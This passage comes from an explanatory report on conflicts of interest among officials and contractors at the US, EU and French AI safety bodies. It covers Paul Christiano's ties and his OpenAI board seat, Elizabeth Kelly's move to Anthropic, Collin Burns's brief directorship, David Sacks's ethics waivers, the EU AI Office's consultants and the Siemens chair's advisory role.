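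The impartiality regulation leaves less room for that argument, because it covers any person or organization that the official has served as a trustee in the past year, whether or not money was involved. Christiano had technically served the trust, not Anthropic, but the trust existed only to oversee Anthropic, and a reasonable outsider would see little difference between them. On a cautious reading, he should have stayed out of matters in which Anthropic was a party until April 2025, unless NIST decided that it needed him to take part.

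He was also an old friend of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They were colleagues at OpenAI and shared a home in the mid-2010s, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. The impartiality regulation automatically covers current members of an official's household, but not former housemates. An ethics officer could still have considered the friendship, particularly together with the trusteeship.

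The same one-year rule applied to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that Christiano founded in 2021, if he worked there until he entered government. If he kept a seat on its board, the criminal statute would have applied for as long as he held it. METR is a less clear case, because Christiano launched it as a team inside ARC but it had been separate since late 2023. If he held no post at METR after the split, the rules would not automatically have barred him from helping to choose it as a partner, although most people would probably think he should stay out of that decision.

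Open Philanthropy had funded ARC, but a past grant to an official's former organisation does not by itself create a relationship that the regulation covers. Open Philanthropy was also unlikely to be a party to anything the institute did. If it had become one by offering to pay for a joint project, Christiano should have sought advice before taking part.

| Tie | Dates | Effect under the US rules when he joined in April 2024 |
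|---|---|---|
| Job at OpenAI | 2017 to 2021 | No automatic recusal |
| Any shares in OpenAI | Unknown | Recusal until sale or waiver |
| Anthropic's trust | Until April 2024 | Recusal from Anthropic matters until April 2025, on a cautious reading |
| Friendship with Dario Amodei | From the mid-2010s or earlier | No automatic recusal |
| ARC | From 2021 | Recusal until about April 2025 if he had just left, or longer if he kept a post |
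| METR | Separate from ARC since late 2023 | No automatic recusal unless he held a post there |
| Open Philanthropy | Past funder of ARC | No automatic recusal |
| Belief in catastrophic risk | Before and after 2024 | None |

The one-year recusals would have applied only to matters with specific parties, such as a test of one company's model, a grant or a contract. Christiano could still have written general guidance on testing for dangerous abilities, even though Anthropic would be among the companies using it. Any financial interest would have restricted him more, because the rules on financial interests also cover matters about an identifiable group, and a standard aimed at a handful of frontier developers may count as one.

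Christiano appears to have no published ethics agreement. The federal government routinely publishes such agreements for officials who need Senate confirmation, which his post did not require. NIST's announcement of his appointment contains no conditions. The Commerce Department may well have given him careful instructions in private, but outsiders could not tell whether he had sold any shares or which companies he had to avoid. By contrast, the British register for Ian Hogarth listed four companies, although it came sixteen months late.

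### The testing agreements of August 2024

These gaps became more important in August 2024, four months after Christiano started, when the institute signed its memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) quotes Kelly as the institute's spokesperson. It is unclear whether Christiano negotiated the agreements, advised on them or stayed out of them. He was an obvious person to consult, since he was in charge of the tests they made possible.

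An agreement with a single company is a matter with a specific party. On the cautious reading, Christiano needed NIST's authorisation to work on the agreement with Anthropic, where he had been a trustee until that spring. If he had no shares, he didn't need authorisation to work on the agreement with OpenAI, which had employed him for about four years. The rule depends on how recent a tie is and not on how long it lasted, which makes it easy to apply but doesn't always match the strength of a person's loyalties.

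NIST had good reason to authorise him, because an institute with a handful of employees could not easily keep its head of AI safety away from one of its first two partners for eight months. The authorisation could also have been narrow. For example, he could have decided which abilities to test while Kelly settled the terms of access and somebody else approved the findings. Publishing the authorisation would have been better still, since a public record of his recusals would not have deprived the institute of any expertise.

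### Belief in catastrophe and the science of measurement

The objections to Christiano's beliefs began with his estimates of the risk from AI. On a podcast in 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent and the overall chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level at perhaps as much as 50 per cent. In a blog post that Ars Technica also described, he gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover and a 20 per cent chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He put the chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future by the end of those ten years at 46 per cent.

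These estimates cover different events, and "doom" is a misleading word for the largest of them. Christiano thought AI systems might take over without killing everyone, or people might die because technology was changing the world too fast, even if AI wasn't the direct cause. He said the figures were his guesses, with no calibrated model behind them.

Some critics saw this admission as the problem. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded an independent AI research institute, accused him of inventing random numbers. Her objection would be strong if NIST planned to publish the probability of human extinction as a scientific finding. NIST specializes in measurements that other laboratories can repeat and compare with a known reference, and no such reference exists for that probability.

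Christiano's job, though, was to test what models could do. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network can have a written procedure, a comparison group and a score that a second team can check. It does not use the evaluator's estimate of the chance of extinction. One of Politico's sources complained that people who worked on existential risk had no benchmarks, and the House committee had similar doubts about the field's methods. If the tests were that weak, they would have been weak whoever ran them, and it was sensible to hire someone who had spent years trying to improve them.

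Beliefs can still influence results in less obvious ways. A tester who finds that a model can't do something dangerous has to decide how much longer to try, because better instructions, extra tools or further training might bring out an ability that the first attempt missed. Someone who expects catastrophe may keep searching after a sceptic would have stopped, and may regard every negative result as provisional. Before joining NIST, Christiano had written that people faced "a much larger risk from underestimating model capabilities" than from causing an accident while testing them.

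The best evidence that Christiano's fears did not dictate his findings is ARC's 2023 test of GPT-4. ARC concluded that the model was "ineffective" at copying itself and surviving without human help, a result that a group wanting to frighten people could have described more ominously. But this was one early test of a model that was probably far from having the ability, so it is weak evidence of how ARC would have judged a close case.

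Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected instead that the executive order directed NIST towards "fantasy scenarios". She thought the institute should study what people do with technology. On her account, a sceptic in Christiano's post would have had much the same instructions, so the appointment reflected the government's priorities more than it shaped them. That is mostly right, although the head of AI safety would have had some freedom to choose between tests for misuse by people and tests for loss of control.

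Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who co-founded the non-profit Humane Intelligence, worried about this freedom and warned of "ideological and political perspectives wrapped up in scientific language". She argued that deciding what to measure is a way of deciding what AI governance is about. But someone who agreed with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that the debate over existential risk was "wildly overblown" would have had to make such choices too. A better safeguard is to have people who disagree settle the procedure in advance, including how hard the testers should try and what result would count as worrying.

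Christiano's beliefs and his connections to AI companies would probably have pushed him in opposite directions, though some critics treated them as a single problem. Shares in OpenAI would have given him a reason to go easy on its models, while a fear of AI takeover would have made him harsher towards OpenAI and every other AI company. Even if warnings of catastrophe help large companies against smaller rivals, as some critics of effective altruism argue, that doesn't show that Christiano wanted to help them. Arguments about his philosophy also can't settle whether he owned shares, a question of fact that NIST could have answered in a sentence.

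### Joining OpenAI's board in 2026

Christiano stayed at the institute when the Trump administration turned it into CAISI, and became a senior technical adviser. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in its business. He would also sit on the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company, and attend meetings of the business's board as a non-voting observer. The OpenAI Foundation gives him a full seat only on its own board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as a director of both the foundation and the business.

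He kept his government post. According to a footnote in the Foundation's announcement, he "will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations." Financial News reported that he had left CAISI but was still advising a safety office in the Commerce Department. The Foundation's statement is probably more reliable, and it describes the CAISI post in the present tense.

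The law is much stricter about a current board seat than about a job that ended in 2021. Because Christiano is a director of the Foundation, the criminal statute treats its financial interests as his own. He would need a waiver to take part in any government matter likely to affect the value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI, whatever he personally owns or earns. A separate statute generally bars serving officials from representing outsiders before federal agencies, with looser limits for some part-time advisers. He could therefore advise OpenAI at board meetings but, in most circumstances, could not represent it before CAISI.

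Christiano's recusal covers every model evaluation, not just those of OpenAI's products. This makes sense because a damaging report on a competitor's model could send the competitor's customers to OpenAI, so a director of OpenAI's parent body should not write one. But evaluation had been the core of Christiano's government work. He could still advise on research or general standards, although a standard that affected only a few frontier developers would raise the same problem. It is unclear from the footnote whether "OpenAI-related matters" includes such a standard.

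The recusal also can't remove what Christiano already knows. Through CAISI, he may have seen unreleased models and confidential test results from competitors of OpenAI, which he now helps to govern. Matt Clifford's position at ARIA raised a similar problem, and he had announced his resignation as its chair two days before Christiano's appointment. Christiano's overlap was arguably more serious, because ARIA funds research while CAISI tests the products of the companies concerned. However, Clifford had chaired a public body, and an adviser has less authority than a chair to use on a company's behalf.

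The announcement gives no start date for the recusal. The criminal statute already applies while an official is negotiating for an outside post, including a directorship, so if Christiano began discussing the seat in the summer, he should have stopped working on OpenAI's models then. He may have done so, but a footnote about what he "will" do from September doesn't show whether he did.

Critics saw the appointment as part of a wider effort by AI companies to influence regulation by recruiting officials. Financial News also pointed to Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and joined OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI defended the appointment by saying it wanted board members who would challenge its assumptions, and it called Christiano "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate.

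His own statement gives that defence some support. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) says that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He said that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He did not mention his government post, and the Foundation's footnote gives outsiders very little evidence to verify how he keeps the two roles apart.

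## Moves between the US institute and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

Christiano joined OpenAI's board without leaving the government. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left the government before joining Anthropic, one of the two companies whose models she had arranged to test. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the institute, but he lost the job within days.

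### Elizabeth Kelly's departure

Kelly stepped down on 5 February 2025, about a year after her appointment, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Donald Trump had returned to office sixteen days earlier, and it was unclear what he would do with an institute founded under Joe Biden. Kelly had also worked on economic policy in Biden's White House, so her exit was not surprising.

Kelly became Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*, a short profile, describes the job only as working to ensure that AI benefits everyone. Her job title suggests that she finds socially useful applications for Anthropic's models and does not deal with the government's testers. Her exact start date is unclear.

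As director, Kelly almost certainly took a personal part in the August 2024 agreement with Anthropic, so the permanent ban on representing others before the government covers that agreement. According to NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly*, her role was "executive leadership, management, and oversight" of the whole institute, so the two-year ban, which expires in February 2027, extends to tests she never looked at. If she counted as a senior official, which depends mainly on salary, her one-year ban on contacting her old agency on Anthropic's behalf ended in February 2026.

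These bans apply to particular matters, not to Anthropic as a whole. A test of a new Claude model that began after Kelly left is probably a new matter, so she would now be free to call the institute about it. An ethics officer might disagree if the test took place under the 2024 agreement. The institute, renamed CAISI in June 2025, has since renegotiated that agreement, which makes it harder to say where the old matter ends.

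The bans also leave Kelly free to advise Anthropic behind the scenes, even on the 2024 agreement. Having run the institute, she knows which results its testers find alarming and how they make decisions. It is unknown whether she has given such advice, and outsiders have no way to find out.

OpenAI had a separate reason to care about the move, because the institute could also test OpenAI's models before release. The statute on former officials does little to stop someone from using a competitor's secrets in a new job, so OpenAI would have to rely on its confidentiality terms with the institute and on other secrecy laws.

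If Kelly had negotiated for a job with Anthropic while she was still director, she would have had to stop working on matters that affected the company. There is no evidence that she negotiated for one during that time. As director, she also reached similar agreements with Anthropic and its main rival, which slightly weakens any suspicion of favouritism.

The American statute did not require Kelly to get approval for the job, although a British civil servant of similar rank would have needed it. She also had no continuing duties to recuse herself from because she had left her public post, unlike Matt Clifford when he announced his move to Anthropic. A complete ban on working for developers would close the gap on private advice, but it would make recruitment harder for an institute that already pays much less than developers do.

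### Two accounts of Collin Burns's removal

The Commerce Department's account of what happened to Burns was published first. On 23 April 2026, the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that the department had selected Chris Fall as director while Burns was "in the onboarding process" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction.

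The Washington Post published a different account the next day. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the Post reported that Burns had been asked to resign as director and that his removal came after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

| | Washington Post | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's position | Director | Chosen as director, still in onboarding |
| Who made the decision | The White House | The department |
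| How he lost the post | A request to resign | The selection of Fall in his place |
| Reason | His past job at Anthropic | None beyond a change of direction |

Both accounts could be true, since new federal employees often have paperwork left after their first day, and Burns could have been in the post while still in onboarding. In its comments to the Daily Signal, the department did not deny that his work at Anthropic was the reason. The site corrected its article, which had originally stated that Burns would leave CAISI. The reporter or one of her sources had apparently thought he was already there.

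Later reports mostly agree with the Post. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his departure to his ties to Anthropic and gives his time in the job as four days. Other outlets may have relied on the Post's article, so their agreement adds little evidence. Still, the Post's explanation is the more convincing of the two, because a department does not usually choose a director, start his paperwork and replace him within days for no reason.

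Oddly, the White House only "realised" where Burns had worked, although his most recent employer would have been one of the first things anyone checked. Commerce officials presumably knew and did not expect a problem. If so, the department and the White House failed to coordinate, and Burns had not concealed anything.

### What the ethics rules would have required

It is unclear whether Burns still owned shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, and whether he had agreed to sell any he held or to recuse himself. An ethics officer would have needed those facts first, and the department did not address them in its explanation.

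If Burns owned no shares, the main restriction would have been the one-year rule on former employers, and a deputy could have supervised the tests of Anthropic's models during that year. The institute had faced a similar situation with Christiano, who came straight from Anthropic's trust. Christiano was still an adviser there when Burns lost the post, so the administration did not treat every past link to Anthropic as disqualifying.

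Any Anthropic shares Burns held would have made the problem much harder to solve. Anthropic was still a private company in April 2026, so he might have had to wait for it to arrange or approve a sale. Until then, without a waiver, he would have had to stay out of tests of Anthropic's models and perhaps of its competitors' too. He could have done only part of the director's job, which would have given the department a legitimate reason to choose someone else, but the department should have settled the question before offering him the post.

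### How much the quarrel with Anthropic explains

In April 2026 the administration was in open conflict with Anthropic. The company had refused a Pentagon request for unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a supply chain risk to national security. But the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, according to an Axios report cited by Mitchell. Anthropic had released the model to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities.

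The quarrel could have mattered in two ways. Officials might have feared that Burns would be too lenient with his former employer when the government needed a tough assessment of it, which is an ordinary conflict-of-interest concern. Or they might have wanted nobody from Anthropic in a senior post because they disliked the company, in which case the objection would have had little to do with any private interest of Burns's.

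A dispute that summer shows the ordinary worry had some basis. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's new models because it was concerned about their use in cyberattacks. The controls lasted about two weeks according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, and nearly three according to NDTV. Anthropic said in its defense that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If Burns had been in charge of those researchers, critics would have doubted the finding, however good the tests were. Recusal would have answered the doubt but kept the director out of one of the center's most important matters of the year.

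Even so, politics probably explains most of the decision. None of the accounts cites Burns's work at OpenAI as a problem, although CAISI tested that company's models too. The White House reportedly stepped in, rather than the ethics officials who would normally handle a conflict. No one seems to have said publicly that recusal or selling shares would have been inadequate. Without the quarrel, Burns would probably have kept the job, though he would still have needed a recusal.

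The hostility had also eased by June. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had helped reopen communication with Anthropic after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Burns's appointment might have survived if it had come a few months later. Other researchers at Anthropic could reasonably conclude that a job in government depends on their employer's relationship with the president, which they cannot declare or sell as they could shares.

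### Chris Fall's three months

Fall had spent most of his career in government science. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, he had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, worked for three years at the research organisation MITRE, and then advised the deputy secretary of commerce. None of his listed posts was at an AI developer. The Commerce Department therefore avoided the conflict of interest that Burns would have brought, but gave up Burns's direct experience of building frontier models.

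Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment had always been temporary. If so, the department had not made that clear in April, when its spokesman announced Fall as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. CAISI had also lost influence by the time he left, and NDTV described it as sidelined from some of the administration's biggest AI decisions.

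Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director. He had become director of NIST three weeks earlier and kept that job. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks.

On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain the turnover. In his letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), Khanna wrote that Burns's tenure lasted four days and that "many" believed hostility to Anthropic had caused his removal. He was less cautious in his questions at the end, where he cited public reporting that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, although he had written earlier in the letter that Fall resigned.

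Khanna's main complaint was that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, though Trump had directed it to study them in his AI Action Plan. He also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and why officials had reportedly blocked it from publishing assessments of models. He wanted answers by 1 September.

An outsider who suspects that a director favours a former employer can compare the center's published reports on that company with its reports on others. If the center publishes neither its reports nor the terms of its testing agreements, the outsider can judge only by the director's career, and a past job looks more suspicious than it needs to.

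Raman was still acting director in early November, by which time the center had been renamed CAISSI. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), citing two former government officials, reports that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but an official who can lose her post in four days has a strong reason to avoid unwelcome results, and selling her shares would not change that.

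### The waivers for David Sacks

The White House had been far more accommodating to David Sacks, who became its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and remained a partner while he worked for the president. He served as a special government employee, a part-time status limited to 130 days' work a year. In September 2025 Senator Warren's office (2025) opened an inquiry into whether he had exceeded the limit.

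*U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reported that Sacks and Craft Ventures first sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. The remaining holdings included private ones that were hard to sell. On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, gave Sacks a waiver for conflicts in "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as quoted by The Lever.

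A matter of general applicability affects a whole group of companies. The waiver therefore let Sacks work on rules for the crypto industry, but its wording did not cover a contract or investigation involving a single company in which he had invested. The Lever called it a "blanket" waiver, which is a little too strong, although most of a policy adviser's work concerns rules for the whole industry.

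A letter from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, describes more of the waiver's terms (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). The White House accepted that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments. It granted the waiver because his remaining private crypto investments made up less than 3.8 per cent of his total investment assets, which it considered too little to affect his integrity.

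A percentage test favours the very rich. For someone with $1 billion, 3.8 per cent is $38 million. A researcher with $2 million of Anthropic shares and $500,000 of other savings would have 80 per cent of his wealth in the company, and would find it much harder to get a waiver on that basis. This makes some sense, because only the researcher's future depends on one company. But the billionaire could gain far more money from a favourable decision.

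The public could not check the 3.8 per cent figure because Sacks's financial disclosure form was confidential. Warren asked for the form's release and asked what the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees federal ethics rules, had advised. The White House had to consult the office but made the final decision itself. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the waiver.

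The dispute over Sacks's AI holdings peaked in December 2025. He had sold his shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and Craft Ventures kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, a law professor who studies government ethics, called his documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. Sacks replied that the job had cost him a lot of money and that the ethics office had approved his waivers. "Approved" may be too strong for the March waiver, since Warren could not establish whether the office had supported it.

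That month Sacks helped shape an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it for months. The order might have helped hundreds of his companies slightly without singling out any of them. Recusal works badly for decisions of this kind, as Clifford's case in Britain also showed.

Federal ethics law treats a current shareholding much more seriously than a past job, but the administration let Sacks keep his holdings and his influence, while Burns apparently lost his post over where he had worked. Their different jobs explain part of this. Sacks advised on policy, while Burns would have supervised tests of individual companies, which a waiver like the one Sacks received in March 2025 would not have covered. But Burns could have recused himself from Anthropic's tests, and there is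 no sign that the White House considered it.

Sacks left his post as adviser in early 2026 for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump has since asked that council for a report on AI risks. It is unclear whether Sacks still has his AI investments, or whether any waiver covers his work on the report.

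## Similar disputes and rules in the European Union, France and Japan

Unlike the British and American institutes, the European Union's AI Office enforces a law. It is part of the European Commission and supervises compliance with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. From August 2026 the Act allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A biased official or contractor could therefore influence whether a company is fined and how much.

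### The consultants who supported the code of practice

One of the office's first tasks was to organise a code of practice explaining how developers can comply with the Act. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show compliance, so companies cared about its wording. In July, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* that outside consultants would manage the drafting. The Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the text and gave the support contract to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

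Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the contractors and published their findings in April 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes ties between all three and companies that develop or sell AI models:

| Contractor | Reported ties |
|---|---|
| Wavestone | Chosen by Microsoft in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant; won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024; also worked with Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses |
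| Intellera | Owned since April 2024 by Accenture, a partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia |
| CEPS | Counted Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members |

According to an earlier press report, none of Wavestone's clients provided general-purpose models. The campaigners thought they had disproved this, but both accounts could be true, since the clients who paid for help with Copilot may have been the French companies. The problem would remain even then, because a consultancy that helps install a product benefits when more companies buy it.

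It is harder to say what kind of code Wavestone would have wanted. Strict rules might have slowed the spread of Copilot, but Wavestone also advised companies on complying with the AI Act, and complicated rules create more of that work. Intellera's parent, Accenture, probably had more at stake because it earns substantial revenue from generative AI services.

CEPS charged corporate members between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, so the five technology companies together would have paid at most €150,000 a year. That may have been a small part of the think tank's income, but in return members got "input on CEPS research priorities". This was awkward because CEPS was also helping officials to regulate those companies.

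In June 2025, the campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), they argued that the Commission should reject any consultancy with "a vested commercial interest". This is stricter than the EU's Financial Regulation, which requires the Commission to reject a contractor if a conflicting interest could affect its ability to do the work independently and impartially. The Commission therefore has to consider the work the contractor will do as well as what it owns or sells.

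The Commission had asked bidders to state whether they had a conflict of interest. A bidder that considers its partnership with Microsoft harmless can honestly answer no, so the answers are of little use unless officials check them. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties did not automatically amount to a conflict. He wanted to know whether the contractors had declared them and whether the Commission had accepted them or done its own checks. Wavestone would not describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two contractors did not reply to the campaigners.

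People who dealt with the contractors said they handled communications, prepared meetings and collected questions. They also reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting. Summarising gave them the most influence, because nearly 400 organisations were taking part and a drafter short of time might read only the summary of an objection, or never learn of one that the summary left out. The campaigners gave no example of a slanted summary, so their evidence, like that of The Citizens in London, shows a potential conflict rather than an actual one. Publishing the summaries would have let each organisation check how the contractors had presented its views.

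### The Commission's answer and the Ombudsman

The Commission publicly answered a different accusation, that developers had better access to the drafters than everyone else. Developers attended their own workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Other participants attended crowded online meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and vote on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Google made the opposite complaint to the Commission, that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers.

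Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with workshops that only developers could attend, although the drafters had a good reason to consult the people who knew how the models worked. The campaigners said that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions about the consultancies (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

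The campaigners' best evidence of corporate influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical wording, that developers should not have to check every model for large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved this risk from the mandatory list to an optional one. This suggests that lobbying worked, but nothing connects the change to the contractors. The companies could put their case to the drafters without a consultancy's help.

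The Ombudsman had criticised the Commission over a similar contract in 2020. The Commission had hired a division of BlackRock, the investment company, to study how banking rules should take account of environmental and social risks. Keating reported in *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor* that the Ombudsman found the Commission had not adequately considered conflicts of interest and asked it to update its guidelines. BlackRock was writing the study itself, however, while the AI Office's contractors supported experts who wrote the code. The case is therefore a better precedent for how carefully the Commission should check its contractors than for whether it should have rejected these ones.

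Teresa Anjinho, the current Ombudsman, does not appear to have opened an inquiry into the consultancies or published a decision on them. She had three AI inquiries under way when she presented her annual report for 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. One was about possible gaps between the AI Act and the code, including on reporting energy use. Another was about AI standards, on which Anjinho (2025) had asked the Commission for documents. The third was about outside experts using AI to assess funding bids.

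The lack of a finding does not show that the Commission acted properly, because the Ombudsman can close a complaint without an inquiry. Her office has a staff of about 75 and received nearly 3,500 complaints in 2025, 54 per cent more than the year before. Her recommendations are not binding, so even a finding against the Commission would not have cancelled the contract.

### Outside contractors as model testers

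The AI Office hired Wavestone again in November 2026, for more sensitive work. Wavestone announced on 6 November that it was joining a consortium to assess the cyber risks of advanced models. Capgemini, a larger French consultancy, leads the group, which also includes LNE, France's national testing laboratory. The consortium will build evaluation tools and test models on request, and Capgemini expects this work to help the office enforce the AI Act, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*.

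Supporters of the arrangement expect private firms to develop and update tests faster than public bodies could alone. But Wavestone's work could now contribute to a finding against a company whose products it helps to sell. It is unclear whether Wavestone's partnership with Microsoft continues or what the Commission has done about it. LNE could take over any test of a model made by one of the consultancies' partners, if it has enough qualified staff.

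The office chose research groups instead of consultancies to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes the work as developing threat models and benchmarks and assessing frontier models. The consortium's other members include SaferAI, GovAI and SecureBio, which come from the same small field of AI safety research as several of the UK taskforce's first partners. These groups have less reason than a consultancy to protect sales of Copilot, but they may depend on donors and developers much as the taskforce's partners did.

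SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). Using one supplier avoids duplicated effort and may make European and American results easier to compare. But a mistake or bias in SecureBio's methods could affect both governments' tests, and comparing the results would not reveal it.

### The Siemens chair as AI adviser

A louder dispute began in June 2026, when the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special adviser on industrial AI. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, the German engineering company. Siemens had helped secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules only weeks earlier, according to *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026). Snabe advises on policy and does not test models, so his position resembles Matt Clifford's in Downing Street more than anyone's at the AI Office.

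The Commission said that Snabe would suspend his roles on several boards, including those of the software company C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ended in March 2027. It also promised safeguards for his return to industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). Suspension is a weak remedy because it does not affect any shares he owns, and someone who expects to rejoin a board in less than a year still has a reason to please the company.

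He also remained chair of Siemens. This was the first of four objections from Transparency International EU, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and The Good Lobby, which asked the Commission on 10 June to revoke the appointment (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*). If the Commission wanted its advice on industrial AI to reflect how a large manufacturer uses it, it could have invited Siemens to give evidence without making its chair an adviser.

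In August the Commission cited privacy when it refused to release documents from its assessment of Snabe's interests, according to *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser* (Borak, 2026). Privacy is a fair reason to withhold the value of his investments, but a poor reason to withhold which matters he must stay out of. The British government published the matters Hogarth and Clifford had to stay out of, in registers that omitted the value of their shares.

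Anjinho opened an inquiry in September and asked the Commission to reply to the four groups. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory claims in Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* that Snabe owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies and that the appointment "undoubtedly violates the Commission's own ethics rules". Opening an inquiry does not mean that the Ombudsman agrees with these claims.

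### Rules for the scientific panel and EU staff

The AI Act is stricter about the scientific panel, a group of experts who advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. The Act requires members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, to take instructions from no one, and to make a public declaration of interests. The AI Office must also have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts. Implementing Regulation 2025/454 gives the detailed rules for setting up the panel, and in 2025 the Commission invited applications for up to 60 places.

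Besides advising the office, the panel can send it a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and an alert can lead to an investigation. These rules matter because a member with shares in one developer could use that power against a competitor.

The duty to publish declarations is an advantage over the British and American arrangements, under which outsiders often learned of such interests late or not at all. The independence requirement is harder to apply. It clearly excludes an OpenAI employee, but it is less clear whether it excludes a professor whose laboratory receives money from Google, as Yoshua Bengio's did. The Commission has to decide how much funding is too much, and a published declaration at least lets outsiders question its decision.

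The AI Office's own staff come under the general rules for EU officials. They must tell their institution about any job, paid or unpaid, that they plan to take within two years of leaving. The institution can impose conditions, or forbid the job if it relates to their recent work and could conflict with the institution's interests. An evaluator who wanted to move to Anthropic would therefore face a check that American law does not require.

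How well such a check works depends on how the resulting restrictions are enforced. Of the 15 EU agencies the Ombudsman examined, only four monitored whether former staff obeyed their restrictions, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman urges EU agencies to close revolving door gaps in conflict policies*. Those figures don't cover the AI Office, which is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency.

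### France's committee on generative AI

The French government set up a committee on generative AI in September 2023. Its members included Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, and Meta's Yann LeCun. Their employers were well known, but the committee advised on public support for AI, from which their companies could benefit. Unlike a testing institute, the committee did not evaluate models, so its members could not influence the evaluation of a particular one.

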